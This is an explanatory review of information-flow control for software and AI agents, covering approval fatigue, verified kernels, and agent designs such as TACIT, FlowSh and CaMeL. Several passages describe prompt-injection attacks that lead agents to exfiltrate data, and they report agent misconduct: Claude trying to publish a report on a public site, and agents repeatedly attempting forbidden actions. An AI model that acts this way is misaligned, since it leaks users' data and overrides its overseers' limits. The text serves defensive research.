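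Utility loss depended on how the agents were connected. In a star, agents communicate through a central agent, which soon picks up the sensitive label and spreads it. In a mesh, every agent can contact every other directly. With five working agents and four sensitive calls out of 20, the star lost about five percentage points more utility than an ideal network with only the links the task needed, while the mesh matched the ideal. Across nine networks, the rank correlation between utility loss and density (the share of possible links that exist) was −0.96. Using more agents also reduced the loss, as did giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them. But the number of links to monitor in a mesh rises from 10 with five agents to 190 with 20.

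Gregory and colleagues conclude that design alone can't remove "utility loss", which they define as the share of tool calls that introduce sensitive data or run under a sensitive label. Many such calls would succeed in practice. The conclusion also follows partly from the definition, because if 10 of 20 calls introduce sensitive data, the loss is at least 50% in any network. The simulator measures how far labels spread, but not how many tasks fail or how many exceptions people would have to make.

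### Alarms about leaks that can't happen

Implicit flows cause a similar problem in ordinary programs. Consider these two lines:

```
name = record.name        // fails if the record is missing
publish(opening_hours)    // runs only if line 1 succeeded
```

A strict checker raises an alarm at line 2 because the opening hours appear only if the secret record exists. The alarm is false if the record always exists at this point, but the reviewer has to read the code that produces the record to know whether it does.

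Dave King and colleagues studied such alarms in *Implicit Flows* (2008), using a tool called JLift to trace flows through Java code for authentication and cryptography. JLift found many real implicit flows but also raised an extremely high number of false alarms. Most of the false alarms came from errors that could in theory occur at almost any line, such as using a missing object.

False alarms can use up most of a reviewer's time. In an invented case with 200 alarms, of which 10 are real, a reviewer who spends five minutes on each alarm needs almost 17 hours, or 100 minutes for every real leak. The checker was supposed to make this code reading unnecessary. The reviewer could set the checker to ignore implicit flows, but it would then miss the real ones that King and colleagues found. Declaring an exception at each alarm would also stop the alarms, but it would hide the exceptions that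 matter among routine ones, as happened in the SIF applications.

### Four questions about an exception

Andrei Sabelfeld and David Sands, in a 2009 survey of research on declassification, sorted the various rules by what information a program releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, and when. A reviewer can ask all four questions about the line that publishes the clinic's flu count:

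- **What?** The count should cover enough patients that it doesn't disclose anyone's result.
- **Who?** The clinic's program should decide on the release, and a visitor to the website should have no influence over it.
- **Where?** Only this line should turn secret data into public data.
- **When?** The release should happen after the day's results are complete.

A good answer to one question doesn't settle the others. In the poker program, for example, Jif checked the "who" but left the "when" to the programmers.

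Robust declassification deals mainly with "who", but it also stops an attacker from choosing what a program releases. Suppose a programmer replaced `count(results, "flu")` with `count(results, comment)`. A visitor could then type the name of any disease and learn how many patients had it. The count would carry the label "secret, untrusted", and a checker that enforces robust declassification would block its release.

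*FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to agents that run shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. In tests, FlowSh treated network requests as Microsoft's policy treats Teams messages, allowing them if the context was trusted or the recipient was permitted to read the data. An agent can still make a bad decision without any attacker. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. If Claude had read only trusted data, FlowSh's rule would have allowed this. Kim and colleagues note that users can remove the allowance for trusted data, which would catch such mistakes but might require more approvals for harmless work.

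### Dropping the labels of unused documents

The best exception for a reviewer is one that nobody has to make. When an agent reads ten documents and uses two, it may be safe to ignore the labels of the other eight. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, propose a way to do this:

1. The language model writes an answer using all the documents.
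2. The software removes the documents with the most restrictive labels and measures how likely the model would be to write the same answer from the rest.
3. If the answer is still likely enough, the model writes a new one from the remaining documents alone. The system returns the new answer with their less restrictive label.

The last step provides the safety because the new answer can't repeat text from a document the model wasn't given. If the software wrongly decides that a secret document didn't matter, the new answer may be worse, but it won't contain the document's text. A small implicit flow may remain because the system used the secret document to decide whether to lower the label. Someone who sees whether the answer is published might learn a little from that decision.

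Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method on 40 short conversations in which an agent searched the web, emails or a calendar. In 20 of them, the correct label was less restrictive than the usual join. The method improved the label in 17 of those 20 with a small model and in 19 with a larger one. On a harder set of questions about news articles, it found the better label in 57% of the cases where one was possible with the smaller model and 39% with the larger one. Both were Llama-2 models, which are now old, and the agent conversations involved at most two retrieved documents at a time.

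The method needs extra model calls, and their number can grow quickly when there are many different labels. An attacker could also block useful work by adding distracting documents that keep the label restrictive. And the method can't help when the task requires the secret document. If the clinic's agent has to use a patient's record to write to an outside specialist, the letter is secret and someone still has to decide whether to send it.

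### Planning around the policy

An agent can also avoid some approvals by planning with the policy in mind. Many agents ask a person before every action with consequences, such as sending an email. With information-flow control, they need to ask only when an action fails the policy check. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) counted the approvals that four designs needed on a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks.

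The simplest design asks for approval of every consequential action, and the second adds basic flow checks. FIDES, an earlier system, also hides untrusted text from the model that plans the work. Prudentia, the researchers' own design, also shows the planning model the policies and current labels, and requires it to justify opening hidden text. The table gives the average number of approvals over the whole benchmark, with the share of tasks completed in brackets.

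| Design | GPT-4o | o3-mini | o4-mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about every consequential action | 59.4 (72.2%) | 48.2 (62.5%) | 48.6 (70.1%) | 52.0 (72.3%) |
| Basic flow checks | 39.4 (72.2%) | 32.4 (62.5%) | 34.6 (70.1%) | 40.4 (72.3%) |
| FIDES | 7.8 (56.3%) | 18.8 (64.3%) | 36.8 (75.7%) | 41.3 (78.9%) |
| Prudentia | 23.8 (61.4%) | 16.4 (69.8%) | 19.2 (73.2%) | 7.3 (80.0%) |

Basic flow checks removed 22% to 34% of the approvals without changing how many tasks the agents completed. Prudentia did best with GPT-5, where about nine in ten completed tasks needed no approval. With GPT-4o, Prudentia needed three times as many approvals as FIDES but also completed more tasks.

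The counts include only completed tasks and assume that a person would approve every request. In most of the failed attempts, the agent kept trying actions that the policy forbade. Kolluri and colleagues reasonably expect a user to notice this and stop the agent, but before doing so the user would see some requests that the table doesn't count.

Prudentia can replace several approvals with one broader approval. Suppose an email lists ten jobs that each require a trusted context. The agent can read the email as untrusted and request approval ten times, or ask the user once to endorse the email and then do all ten jobs. The second option is quicker, but the user has to judge the email before seeing what the agent will do with it. If one of the jobs is malicious and the user misses it, the user won't be prompted again before the agent does it.

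Kolluri and colleagues decided against a similar shortcut for declassification. They argue that the decision to release private information depends heavily on the situation, so a person should approve each action. This seems right, since a patient's record may be suitable for one specialist and not for another. But tasks involving private information will then keep producing separate approval requests.

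### Judging an action instead of code

An approval can be easier to judge than code because it concerns one case. Someone reviewing the line that releases the flu count has to imagine every evening it might run, while a person asked to approve "Flu cases today: 1" may notice immediately that the count could identify the patient.

An approval request has to show what will happen, though. Kim and colleagues describe an agent that compares published papers with a user's confidential design. One paper contains hidden instructions to install a program, `acme-compare`, which sends the design to an attacker. An approval request that shows only the installation command looks routine. FlowSh runs the command on a temporary layer over the real files and records which files it reads and changes. If the changes break the policy, the user sees which protected files the command would overwrite and can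 discard the changes.

Network requests are harder to present this way because nobody can take back data that has left. FlowSh blocks a forbidden request and lets the agent ask for permission to try again with a new command. The user must decide before that command runs, based on the destination and the label rather than the finished message. File changes have a different drawback. The user must accept or reject all of a command's changes together, including those the policy would have allowed.

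Kim and colleagues tested FlowSh with a recent model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 office and software tasks and on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out through a shell. They compared FlowSh with an unrestricted shell in which a person had to approve every call that might be unsafe.

| | Approvals per completed task | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Office and software tasks, unrestricted shell | 6.7 | 96.1% |
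| Office and software tasks, FlowSh | 1.2 | 88.2% |
| Terminal-Bench, unrestricted shell | 9.7 | 77.5% |
| Terminal-Bench, FlowSh | 0.4 | 67.8% |

Precise labels account for much of this reduction. A cruder version of flow control labelled the output of every shell command secret and untrusted, and required approval for each command. It needed 9.4 approvals per completed task on Terminal-Bench, almost as many as the unrestricted shell.

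In the office and software tasks, all 52 remaining approval requests in completed runs came from tasks that combined untrusted data with secrets. When nobody was available to approve requests, FlowSh still completed every run of the other tasks, but its success on the combined ones fell from 21 of 27 runs to 6. This drop is measured task failure, unlike the simulator's utility loss. These results suggest that label creep is a minor problem for some jobs but a serious one for an agent that has to read strangers' messages alongside private files.

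Even a clear approval covers only one action, whereas a signature on a Sesame region lasts until the code changes. In a hypothetical example, a reviewer who spends 30 minutes on a release point four times a year spends two hours a year in total. If the clinic's staff instead approve 40 requests a day at 15 seconds each, they spend about 42 hours over 250 working days. Each request is much easier than the code review, but together the requests take about 20 times as long.

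### When people stop reading the prompts

The 42-hour figure also depends on people continuing to read. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approved about 93% of permission prompts, and that approval fatigue appeared within weeks. Anthropic later reported a figure of 97%. Most of the prompts were probably for safe commands, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself prove carelessness.

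An experiment gives stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than they would at work. Anthropic also used the results to argue for replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

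At the rates Kim and colleagues measured, a person would see 50 prompts after seven or eight office and software tasks with the unrestricted shell, and after just over 40 tasks with FlowSh. In 39 of the 45 attacks that reached the model, FlowSh's first request was about the attack itself, so no harmless prompts came before it. This should help people pay attention, but Kim and colleagues used a simulated approver who never made a mistake. They say nobody has tested whether the information FlowSh provides leads to better decisions.

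An approval can undo the guarantee. With no approver, FlowSh stopped all 40 attacks in the test and completed 58.8% of the office and software tasks. With an approver, it completed 88.2%, but security then depended on that person refusing the right requests. If people judged FlowSh's requests as poorly as the testers judged Claude Code's, they would stop only about one attack in seven.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent submits for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject many plans because they prefer another approach, not because they see a danger. But the difference suggests that people read a plan more closely than a command late in a long session, so one well-described exception may get a better review than many small ones.

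Users also create standing exceptions to get rid of prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that allowed some shell commands without asking. Anthropic found that 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed anything run through a language such as Python, which is almost as broad. A user can write such a rule in seconds to finish one task, and it then lets commands run without review in later tasks that nobody has thought about.

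Some prompts can be removed without granting such broad permission. Anthropic cut permission prompts by 84% when it let Claude Code write freely inside the user's project and blocked network access by default. It isolated Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work, more strictly because it didn't expect office workers to judge shell commands. Cowork runs commands in a separate virtual machine that can reach only the folders and connections that the user or an administrator has allowed. Whoever sets those limits decides in advance what the agent may reach, which is closer to reviewing a policy than to approving each command.

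## What must be trusted or checked besides the policy?

Anthropic's limits on Cowork hold only if the virtual machine that enforces them works. Every system described so far likewise depends on software that most of its users never read. If that software has a fault, data can leak even if people have judged every policy, label and exception correctly. Some requirements also cannot be expressed as flow rules, so somebody has to check them in another way.

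### Sharing the cost of a checker

The trusted part of Sesame is larger than the four applications that Dak Albab and colleagues tested it on. The prototype has about 12,000 lines of Rust, while the applications have 11,200 in total. The prototype includes 4,200 lines for the automatic analyser, 2,100 for a web framework and 500 for a database library. Sesame also relies on the Rust compiler, Rust's standard code for lists and other collections, and the sandbox software.

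In the earlier formula, T/k is the share of the checker that falls on each of the k applications using it. The four applications average 2,800 lines, of which about 400 are policies and critical regions. If people reviewed each application by reading all of it, k applications of that size would take 2,800k lines of reading. With Sesame they would take 12,000 + 400k. The two are equal when

2,800k = 12,000 + 400k, or k = 5

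If only one application uses Sesame, there are 12,400 lines to read, more than four times as many as without it. If 60 applications use it, each one's share of the checker is 200 lines and its total is 600, about a fifth of the application's length. A line of an analyser is probably harder to read than a line of a homework website, so the break-even point may be higher than these line counts suggest.

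Few organisations would read the code of the compiler or the sandbox. They rely on the many other users of these tools to find faults. The sandbox, for example, also isolates software libraries in the Firefox browser, so there is a good chance that someone else will find its faults. Faults in a new checker with few users are less likely to be found this way.

Sharing also means that one fault can affect every application that uses the shared component. Sesame's analyser accepts a list of low-level functions without inspecting them, because the researchers confirmed by hand that they leak nothing. If one that formats text actually wrote its input to a log, the analyser would approve every region that calls it, in every application. Those regions need no reviewer's signature, so no reviewer would see them. The faulty signature that came with Jif could likewise affect every program that relied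 on it.

Libcrux, a formally verified cryptography library, had a similar problem. According to Symbolic Software (2026), a critic of the company that develops it, a bug in an internal layer corrupted cryptographic operations for users of two libraries built on that layer. The company published only an entry in a database of Rust security problems, which most developers would never see unless they ran a particular tool. When many applications share a component, someone also has to make sure all their developers learn about its faults.

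Still, organisations that share a checker can afford a much better review of it. If 60 organisations would each have spent one day reviewing it, they could instead pay an expert to spend 60 days on it. They could also choose a design that requires them to trust less.

### HiStar

HiStar is an experimental operating system designed to reduce the amount of trusted code. Its kernel, the core that controls everything else, has about 20,000 lines, including the code that runs the hardware devices. *Making Information Flow Explicit in HiStar* (Zeldovich, Boyd-Wickizer and colleagues, 2011) explains that the kernel handles only six types of object, such as threads and blocks of memory, and labels each one. A library of another 20,000 lines provides files, processes and user accounts. It has no special privileges, so the kernel checks the library's information flows like any other program's.

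Zeldovich and colleagues use the open-source virus scanner ClamAV as an example. It has over 40,000 lines of code and a history of security flaws, and it has to read all of a user's private files. On HiStar, these files have a secret label. When the scanner reads them, it takes on that label, and the kernel stops it from sending anything to the network or to the program that downloads virus updates. Only `wrap`, a program of 110 lines, has the authority to remove the label and show the results on the user's screen. A reviewer who trusts the kernel can read `wrap` instead of the scanner.

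They also built a web server from separate programs with different labels. The line counts exclude standard libraries.

| Part of the web server | Lines | What an attacker who controlled it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Launcher, which starts the other parts | 310 | Read requests, including passwords, and then corrupt users' data |
| Request handler | 300 | Use all the data in the attacker's own account, but nobody else's |
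| Password checker | 320 | Use all the data of the one user whose checker it is, without learning the password |
| Keeper of the server's private key | 4,600 | Disclose the key |
| Network software | 350,000 | Interfere with traffic like anyone who controls the connection |
| Encryption software | 340,000 | Corrupt a request or reply, or send unencrypted data to the same user's browser |
| Application | More than 680,000 | Send nonsense to the same user's browser or corrupt that user's data |

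The first four parts have 5,530 lines, about 0.4% of the total. This is a much smaller share than in any of the Sesame applications, partly because HiStar puts labels on whole processes and files. But the launcher's 310 lines can expose every user's password, so a reviewer should read them far more carefully than 310 lines would usually require.

The design works best when a release point returns data to its owner. Zeldovich and colleagues say it would be hard to publish even a single bit from the virus scanner, such as whether any of a user's files are infected. A malicious scanner could use that bit to reveal something else about the files, and a reviewer reading `wrap` couldn't tell whether it had.

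### The seL4 proof

A reviewer of HiStar still has to trust 20,000 lines of kernel code. seL4 is an even smaller kernel, a microkernel that leaves most services to ordinary programs. In *seL4*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues proved mathematically that its 8,830 lines of C enforce flow rules between partitions, which are isolated groups of programs. A partition can contain a whole copy of Linux, and the proof assumes that all software inside the partitions is malicious. Murray and colleagues knew of no such proof for HiStar.

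They didn't reason about the C code directly. An earlier project, which Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in 2009, had proved that the code matches an abstract specification, a simpler description of what the kernel does. That means

behaviours of the code ⊆ behaviours that the specification allows

so anything true of all the allowed behaviours is true of the code. Unfortunately, this isn't enough for secrecy. Suppose the specification lets a request return either 0 or 1. Code that always returned one bit of another partition's secret would match the specification and leak the secret. Murray and colleagues therefore had to remove every choice whose outcome a program could see, which took about 23 of the project's 51 person-months.

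The flow proof has 27,756 lines. The earlier proof took about 25 person-years and, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, has 200,000 lines. Together the two proofs took about 29 person-years and cover fewer than 9,000 lines of code. At the same rate, proving Sesame's 12,000 lines would take about 40 person-years.

Nobody has to read those proofs, because a program called Isabelle checks every step. A reviewer reads the statement that Murray and colleagues proved and the assumptions behind it:

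- The hardware behaves as the model describes, and the compiler and linker translate the C code correctly.
- The kernel's 450 lines of assembly code and its start-up code are correct.
- No device can read or write memory directly.
- The initial configuration matches the policy, and all interrupts (signals from devices) are off except the timer's.
- The configuration includes a spare copy of every capability that crosses from one partition to another. A capability is a token that lets a program use an object.

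The last assumption came from a leak that the proof exposed. seL4 deletes an object when the last capability to it disappears. A partition that gave up its capability could therefore find out whether another partition still held one. Murray and colleagues left this part of the kernel unchanged, required the configuration to keep a spare copy of the capability where no partition could delete it, and proved that this closes the leak. Whoever sets up the system now has to make sure the spare copies are there.

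seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* explains that people no longer need to trust the compiler or linker on some types of processor if the build uses the right settings, because an automatic tool verifies the compiled kernel.

### AI-written proofs

Forty person-years of work would rule out a proof for most checkers, but the effort required is falling quickly. In March, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) showed language models failing to prove a representative theorem from seL4, even after several rounds of correction. By October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. The result was 180 million lines of proofs (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines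 of Proofs*, 2026), about 800 times as much as the two seL4 projects produced.

The properties are narrower than seL4's. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they concern 239 programs that developers already used to test the libraries with random inputs. For any input under 64 megabytes, on a modelled RISC-V processor running Linux, each program exits normally without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers write into code). OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) adds that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for a compression format, zlib, follows the published standard.

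None of these is a flow property. The clinic's `count` function could copy every patient's result into a public file and then exit normally, and a no-crash proof would still hold. But memory errors matter to flow control. Sesame hides protected data behind a scrambled address, which prevents a library from printing the data by accident but not from dumping the program's entire memory. A proof that a library stays within its own memory would remove some of that risk.

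A proof about compiled code also removes the need to trust the compiler, since a compiler bug can't invalidate it. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes one such proof, which AI models produced with expert guidance. It covers a complete Linux program for x86 processors, which are common in desktop computers and servers.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions. The seL4 project supports this, since nearly half of its effort went into making the specification exact enough. Checking only what a proof covers can also miss bugs. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes 105 million test runs of a program whose application code had a proof in the language Lean.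 The runs found no memory errors in that code, but they found two bugs outside the proof's boundary, one of them in the runtime that executes Lean programs.

Proving the checker correct would replace most of T in the burden formula with the theorem and its assumptions, which are much shorter than the code. AI could make such a proof practical even for a checker with few users. The reviewer would still have to read the assumptions closely, because a mistake in them, like a fault in the checker, would affect every application.

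### Requirements that flow rules can't express

Even a perfect checker enforces only flow rules. Adam and colleagues tried to express the 11 privacy policies from the Paralegal study in classic, lattice-based flow control and succeeded with six.

| Result with classic flow control | Policies |
|---|---|
| Works with labels alone | Contile's limits on how it uses data; Hyperswitch's protection of API keys |
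| Works after changes to the code | Permission checks in Atomic and Lemmy; consent checks in Hyperswitch and mCaptcha |
| Doesn't work | Data deletion in Plume, mCaptcha and WebSubmit; Freedit's time limit on stored data; WebSubmit's control over who receives emails |

The deletion policies fail because flow control can forbid a flow but can't require one. The checker's condition, λ(s) ⊑ λ(k) for a source s and a sink k, applies only to flows that the program contains, so a program that does nothing always satisfies it. A deletion policy has a different form:

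for every type of user data t, there is a deletion step d such that t flows to d

A program can break this rule by leaving something out. When users deleted their Plume accounts, the program deleted their posts but not their comments. Every flow in the program was harmless, so no label could have exposed the bug. Paralegal found it by searching for a path from the comments to a deletion query and finding none. After the developers fixed the bug, Paralegal still reported a violation because Plume also kept the pictures and other media that users had uploaded.

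Such requirements can be hard to write too. Adam and colleagues describe a first version of the Plume policy that only required user data to reach a function that deletes it. Plume's code first builds a deletion query and then executes it, so if the deleting function had been marked carelessly, a program could have satisfied the policy by building the query and never running it. The revised policy requires both steps.

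A tool built to catch forbidden flows can fail to detect that a required flow is missing. When an analyser can't determine whether data flows between two points, it usually treats the flow as present. For a rule against leaks, the worst result is a false alarm. For a deletion rule, the analyser may wrongly report that the program deletes data it actually keeps.

The permission and consent policies required code changes because a check like `if allowed(user) then save(data)` decides whether an action happens but doesn't change the data's label. To make the rule visible to a flow checker, a programmer has to pass the data through the check, so that only the check can lower the data's label. The check then becomes a release point that somebody has to review.

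The WebSubmit email policy, which allows emails only to approved addresses, is a less clear-cut failure. Classic flow control can't stop an outside address from entering the approved list, because it always allows data to move to a higher label. With integrity labels like the clinic's, someone could mark outside addresses as untrusted and keep them off a trusted list. Adam and colleagues accept that flow control combined with carefully chosen data types could enforce the policy, but say this would require a substantial rewrite.

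Adam and colleagues chose the policies to test their own tool, so six out of 11 isn't a general estimate of how many privacy rules flow control can express. A different set of applications would give a different number. The limit on deletion is more general because it follows from the form of the rules. Sesame's policies can run ordinary code, but they run only when data is about to leave, so they couldn't detect a missing deletion either.

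### Wrong results, timing and outside commands

A virus scanner that reports every file as clean would satisfy all of HiStar's flow rules. The web server's application could also corrupt a user's own data without breaking a rule, since it needs permission to change that data. Somebody has to find these faults by testing the program, reading its code or proving that it meets a specification.

Timing can also carry information past a flow checker. In seL4, partitions take turns on the processor, and a request to the kernel can delay the end of a turn. Suppose the policy forbids partition A from sending information to partition B. To send a 1 anyway, A makes a request just before its turn ends, so B starts slightly late. To send a 0, A makes no request, and B starts on time. If B could measure the delay reliably and A had 100 turns a second, A could send a 256-bit encryption key in under three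 seconds.

The seL4 proof doesn't cover this channel because its model doesn't describe how long operations take. Murray and colleagues suggest closing the channel by refusing requests near the end of each turn, which would make the system slower. They leave the decision to whoever deploys the kernel. Programs can also signal through the processor's caches, whose contents affect how fast other programs run. Dak Albab and colleagues exclude all timing leaks from Sesame's guarantee. An ordinary code review would probably miss many of these leaks too, since the lines involved look harmless.

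Checkers that examine a single program can lose track of data when it leaves that program. If a program writes a patient's result to a file and later opens the file by name, Paralegal doesn't connect the two steps. The same can happen with a database or an outside command. HiStar handles files and commands better because the kernel labels everything on the machine. When the virus scanner starts a helper program to unpack a file, the helper can't read the private data without taking on its label. But if the clinic sends an order to a supplier's computer, the clinic's checker can decide whether the order may leave but can't show what the supplier's software will do with it.

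### What policy review replaces

A fair comparison counts only the time that code reviewers spend looking for forbidden flows. That time is hard to measure, because someone who reads a function to see whether it works may also notice a leak. In an invented example, a reviewer spends eight hours checking whether an application does what it should and two looking for leaks. If a one-hour review of the policy, labels and release points replaces the search for leaks, the total falls from ten hours to nine. The saving is only 10% because the other eight hours of work are still needed.

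The saving grows if tests or AI-written proofs replace most of those eight hours. It would then make sense for people to read only the policy, the specification and the assumptions. If an organisation would otherwise merge AI-written code without human review, policy review would add an hour of work. The review could prevent serious leaks, but nobody would have checked whether the program deletes what it should or gives the right answers.

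## What is left to review when AI agents write and run code under flow rules?

Much of the code that AI agents write is discarded before anyone could review it. An agent comparing two sets of contracts may write a 20-line program, run it once and delete it, and a busy organisation's agents may do this thousands of times a day. If flow rules make such programs safe to run unread, people only have to review whatever sets the rules.

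### Secrets in a wrapper

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao et al., 2026) describes a system called TACIT. The agent writes short Scala programs instead of calling its tools directly, and TACIT compiles each program before running it. The compiler tracks capabilities, which are values that let a program affect something outside itself, such as an open file or a network connection. A function's type lists the capabilities it holds, so the compiler can distinguish a function that might write to a file from one that only computes a result.

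When the agent reads a file from a folder that someone has marked as classified, TACIT returns the contents in a wrapper called `Classified`. The agent can process the contents with `map`, which applies a function to them and wraps the result again. But `map` accepts only pure functions, which hold no capabilities and therefore have no side effects. With one of the clinic's laboratory results, it would work like this:

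```
val result = readClassified("results/patient12.txt")

result.map(r => r.trim.toUpperCase)         // accepted
result.map(r => { webPage.write(r); r })    // rejected
```

The first `map` removes stray spaces and changes the text to capitals. The second tries to write the result to a web page. The compiler infers the type `String ->{webPage} String` for its function, where `{webPage}` means that the function holds the web page. `map` accepts only a plain `String -> String`, so the compiler rejects the program before any of it runs. Sesame's verified regions follow the same principle, but Sesame needs an analyser to trace every function that a region calls. TACIT can rely on the types instead.

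TACIT also treats the agent's language model as untrusted, because it runs on another company's servers. If the agent prints a wrapped result, the user sees the contents but the agent receives only `Classified(****)`. To summarise a secret document, the agent can pass the wrapped text to a second model that the organisation trusts. The summary comes back wrapped, and anything the agent later computes from it, such as its length, is wrapped too.

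TACIT forbids the agent's programs from using Scala features that bypass the type system, such as casts, which tell the compiler to treat a value as a different type. It also turns errors into ordinary values that it can wrap, since a crash can reveal a secret. It doesn't prevent leaks through timing.

### What people review in TACIT

People don't read the agent's programs, but they do have to read three kinds of code that Odersky and colleagues describe:

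- **The shared library** provides the wrapper, access to files and networks, and the connection to the trusted model. It has about 1,000 lines, and all agents can use it.
- **An interface for each domain** declares the available tools and the types of data they take and return. The interfaces for an airline's and a shop's customer service have a few hundred lines each.
- **An environment for each task** names the particular data and outputs that the agent may use. For comparing contracts, it has two entries, a document database and a file for the summary.

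The amount to review does not grow with the number of programs the agent writes. If an organisation uses TACIT in ten domains, with interfaces of 300 lines each, it has 1,000 + 10 × 300 = 4,000 lines to review, plus a few for each task. It also has to trust the Scala compiler, including the part that tracks capabilities, which is still experimental.

Odersky and colleagues call building the infrastructure "a one-time cost" and say that only the shared library requires expertise in Scala. That description of the cost seems fair for the library, but interfaces have to change when tools do, and the paper doesn't measure how often that happens.

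A line count also understates the review work, because some of these lines need extra care. A library author can mark a module `@assumeSafe`, which tells the compiler to accept it without the usual checks. If the module stores earlier results to save time, for example, the reviewer has to confirm that its hidden storage contains nothing else, much as they would have to check a library signature.

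The types in an interface are also labels, and a missing one is easy to overlook. In the interface that Odersky and colleagues wrote for a benchmark of travel tasks, the function that fetches hotel reviews returns them in a wrapper, but the function that fetches the user's details returns passport and credit card numbers as plain text. The function for sending email accepts plain text, so the compiler would let an agent email the card number to a stranger. This interface may be adequate for the benchmark, where attackers hide instructions in reviews, but anyone who reused it for real customers would have to notice that one line lacks the word `Classified`.

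The reviewer should also consider what an agent could do without breaking any rule. A malicious web page can still influence the agent, and might cause it to delete ordinary files if the environment allows that. If the agent may start other programs, the compiler can't check what those programs do, so safety depends on which commands are permitted. Odersky and colleagues recommend allowing only specific safe commands and adding a sandbox where security is critical.

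### Tests with a marked folder

To test TACIT, Odersky and colleagues put API keys, a database and confidential documents in the `secret` folder of a sample software project. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with each of 10 prompt injections, for 120 trials. Some injections were simple notes in the project's files, while others imitated system messages or supplied ready-made code for reading the secrets. In another 11 trials, the user asked for secrets directly or pretended to have the authority to see them. The researchers ran all 131 trials with two models, each with and without the wrapper.

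| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Trials without a leak, secrets wrapped | 100% | 100% |
| Trials without a leak, secrets unwrapped | 98.5% | 91.6% |
| Ordinary tasks completed, secrets wrapped | 99.2% | 90.0% |
| Ordinary tasks completed, secrets unwrapped | 83.3% | 88.3% |

Without the wrapper, Claude leaked secrets in two trials and MiniMax in 11. Eight of MiniMax's leaks came from the 11 trials with a malicious user. The completion rates cover only the 120 trials with ordinary tasks, some of which involved the secrets, such as summarising a confidential incident report. The wrapper didn't make the agents less useful. Claude's lower rate without it may be an artifact of the test, because Claude often ran out of time or turns and sometimes stopped to warn the user about an attack.

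However, these results don't show whether people would label the right data. Every secret was in one folder that was already labelled as classified. In a real project, someone might have left a password in a configuration file or pasted a customer's details into a test. Unless someone found and labelled this data first, TACIT would give it to the agent as plain text, and the agent could pass it to the outside model without breaking a rule.

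A second test shows how a correct checker can permit something that users may not want. Odersky and colleagues adapted AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, office, messaging and travel tasks, and ran 963 attack trials with each of two other models. One attack counted as successful. An attacker had put an advertisement for a second hotel into the reviews of the hotel the user wanted. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews, including the advertisement. The policy allowed reviews to reach the user, so the type system correctly allowed the quotation. Blocking such advertisements would require a different rule.

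### Four other designs

In CaMeL (2025), a language model writes the whole program before it reads any outside data. An interpreter then runs the program and checks it against the tools' policies. Microsoft is experimenting with the FIDES design (2025) in GitHub Copilot CLI and in its framework for building agents. FlowSh applies flow rules to an agent's shell commands.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) expresses policies as Haskell types. Its system, ELBA, requires the agent to produce a program of a type the developer chose. In one example, an agent compiles a bibliography in which every entry must come from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. Only the function that fetches entries from DBLP can create a value of type `Trusted Bib`, and the function that writes to the bibliography accepts no other type. The agent can sort and filter the entries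 but can't add one it made up.

In a test with 100 topics, ELBA wrote 925 citations, all with the correct authors, year and identifier. An ordinary agent with web search got 19 of 1,002 wrong. A reviewer can start with the types of three functions to understand the policy, but also has to trust the code behind them. The policy doesn't ensure that the papers are relevant to the topic.

The designs leave different work to people:

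| Design | Who writes the policy | Where labels come from | Size of the policy | What a user may have to approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACIT | Developers, with a human review of each environment | Marked folders and the types in interfaces | About 1,000 shared lines and a few hundred per domain | Nothing during the agent's run |
| CaMeL | Deployers or users | The recorded source and permitted readers of each value | Up to one policy per tool | Tool calls that break a policy |
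| FIDES, in Microsoft's prototypes | Authors of tool servers, or whoever sets up the gateway | Tool servers or the gateway | 15 statements in the sample policy for one tool | Actions that break a policy |
| ELBA | Application developers | The source of the data | Three functions and their types in the bibliography example | Nothing; a forbidden action fails |
| FlowSh | Whoever configures the shell | Files, network addresses and tool results | Ten settings, plus labels for the task's files | File changes and network requests that break a policy |

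Writing a separate policy for each tool can leave a lot to review. Microsoft's sample policy for controlling posts to a Teams channel has 15 statements, so 100 tools with policies of that length would need 1,500. Microsoft's gateway has built-in policies that reduce this work. Microsoft also suggests using the safety annotations that some tools already have. For example, a tool that only reads data and contacts nothing outside could always run, while a destructive tool could always require approval. People would then have far fewer policies to write, but they would have to trust the annotations, and many tools have none.

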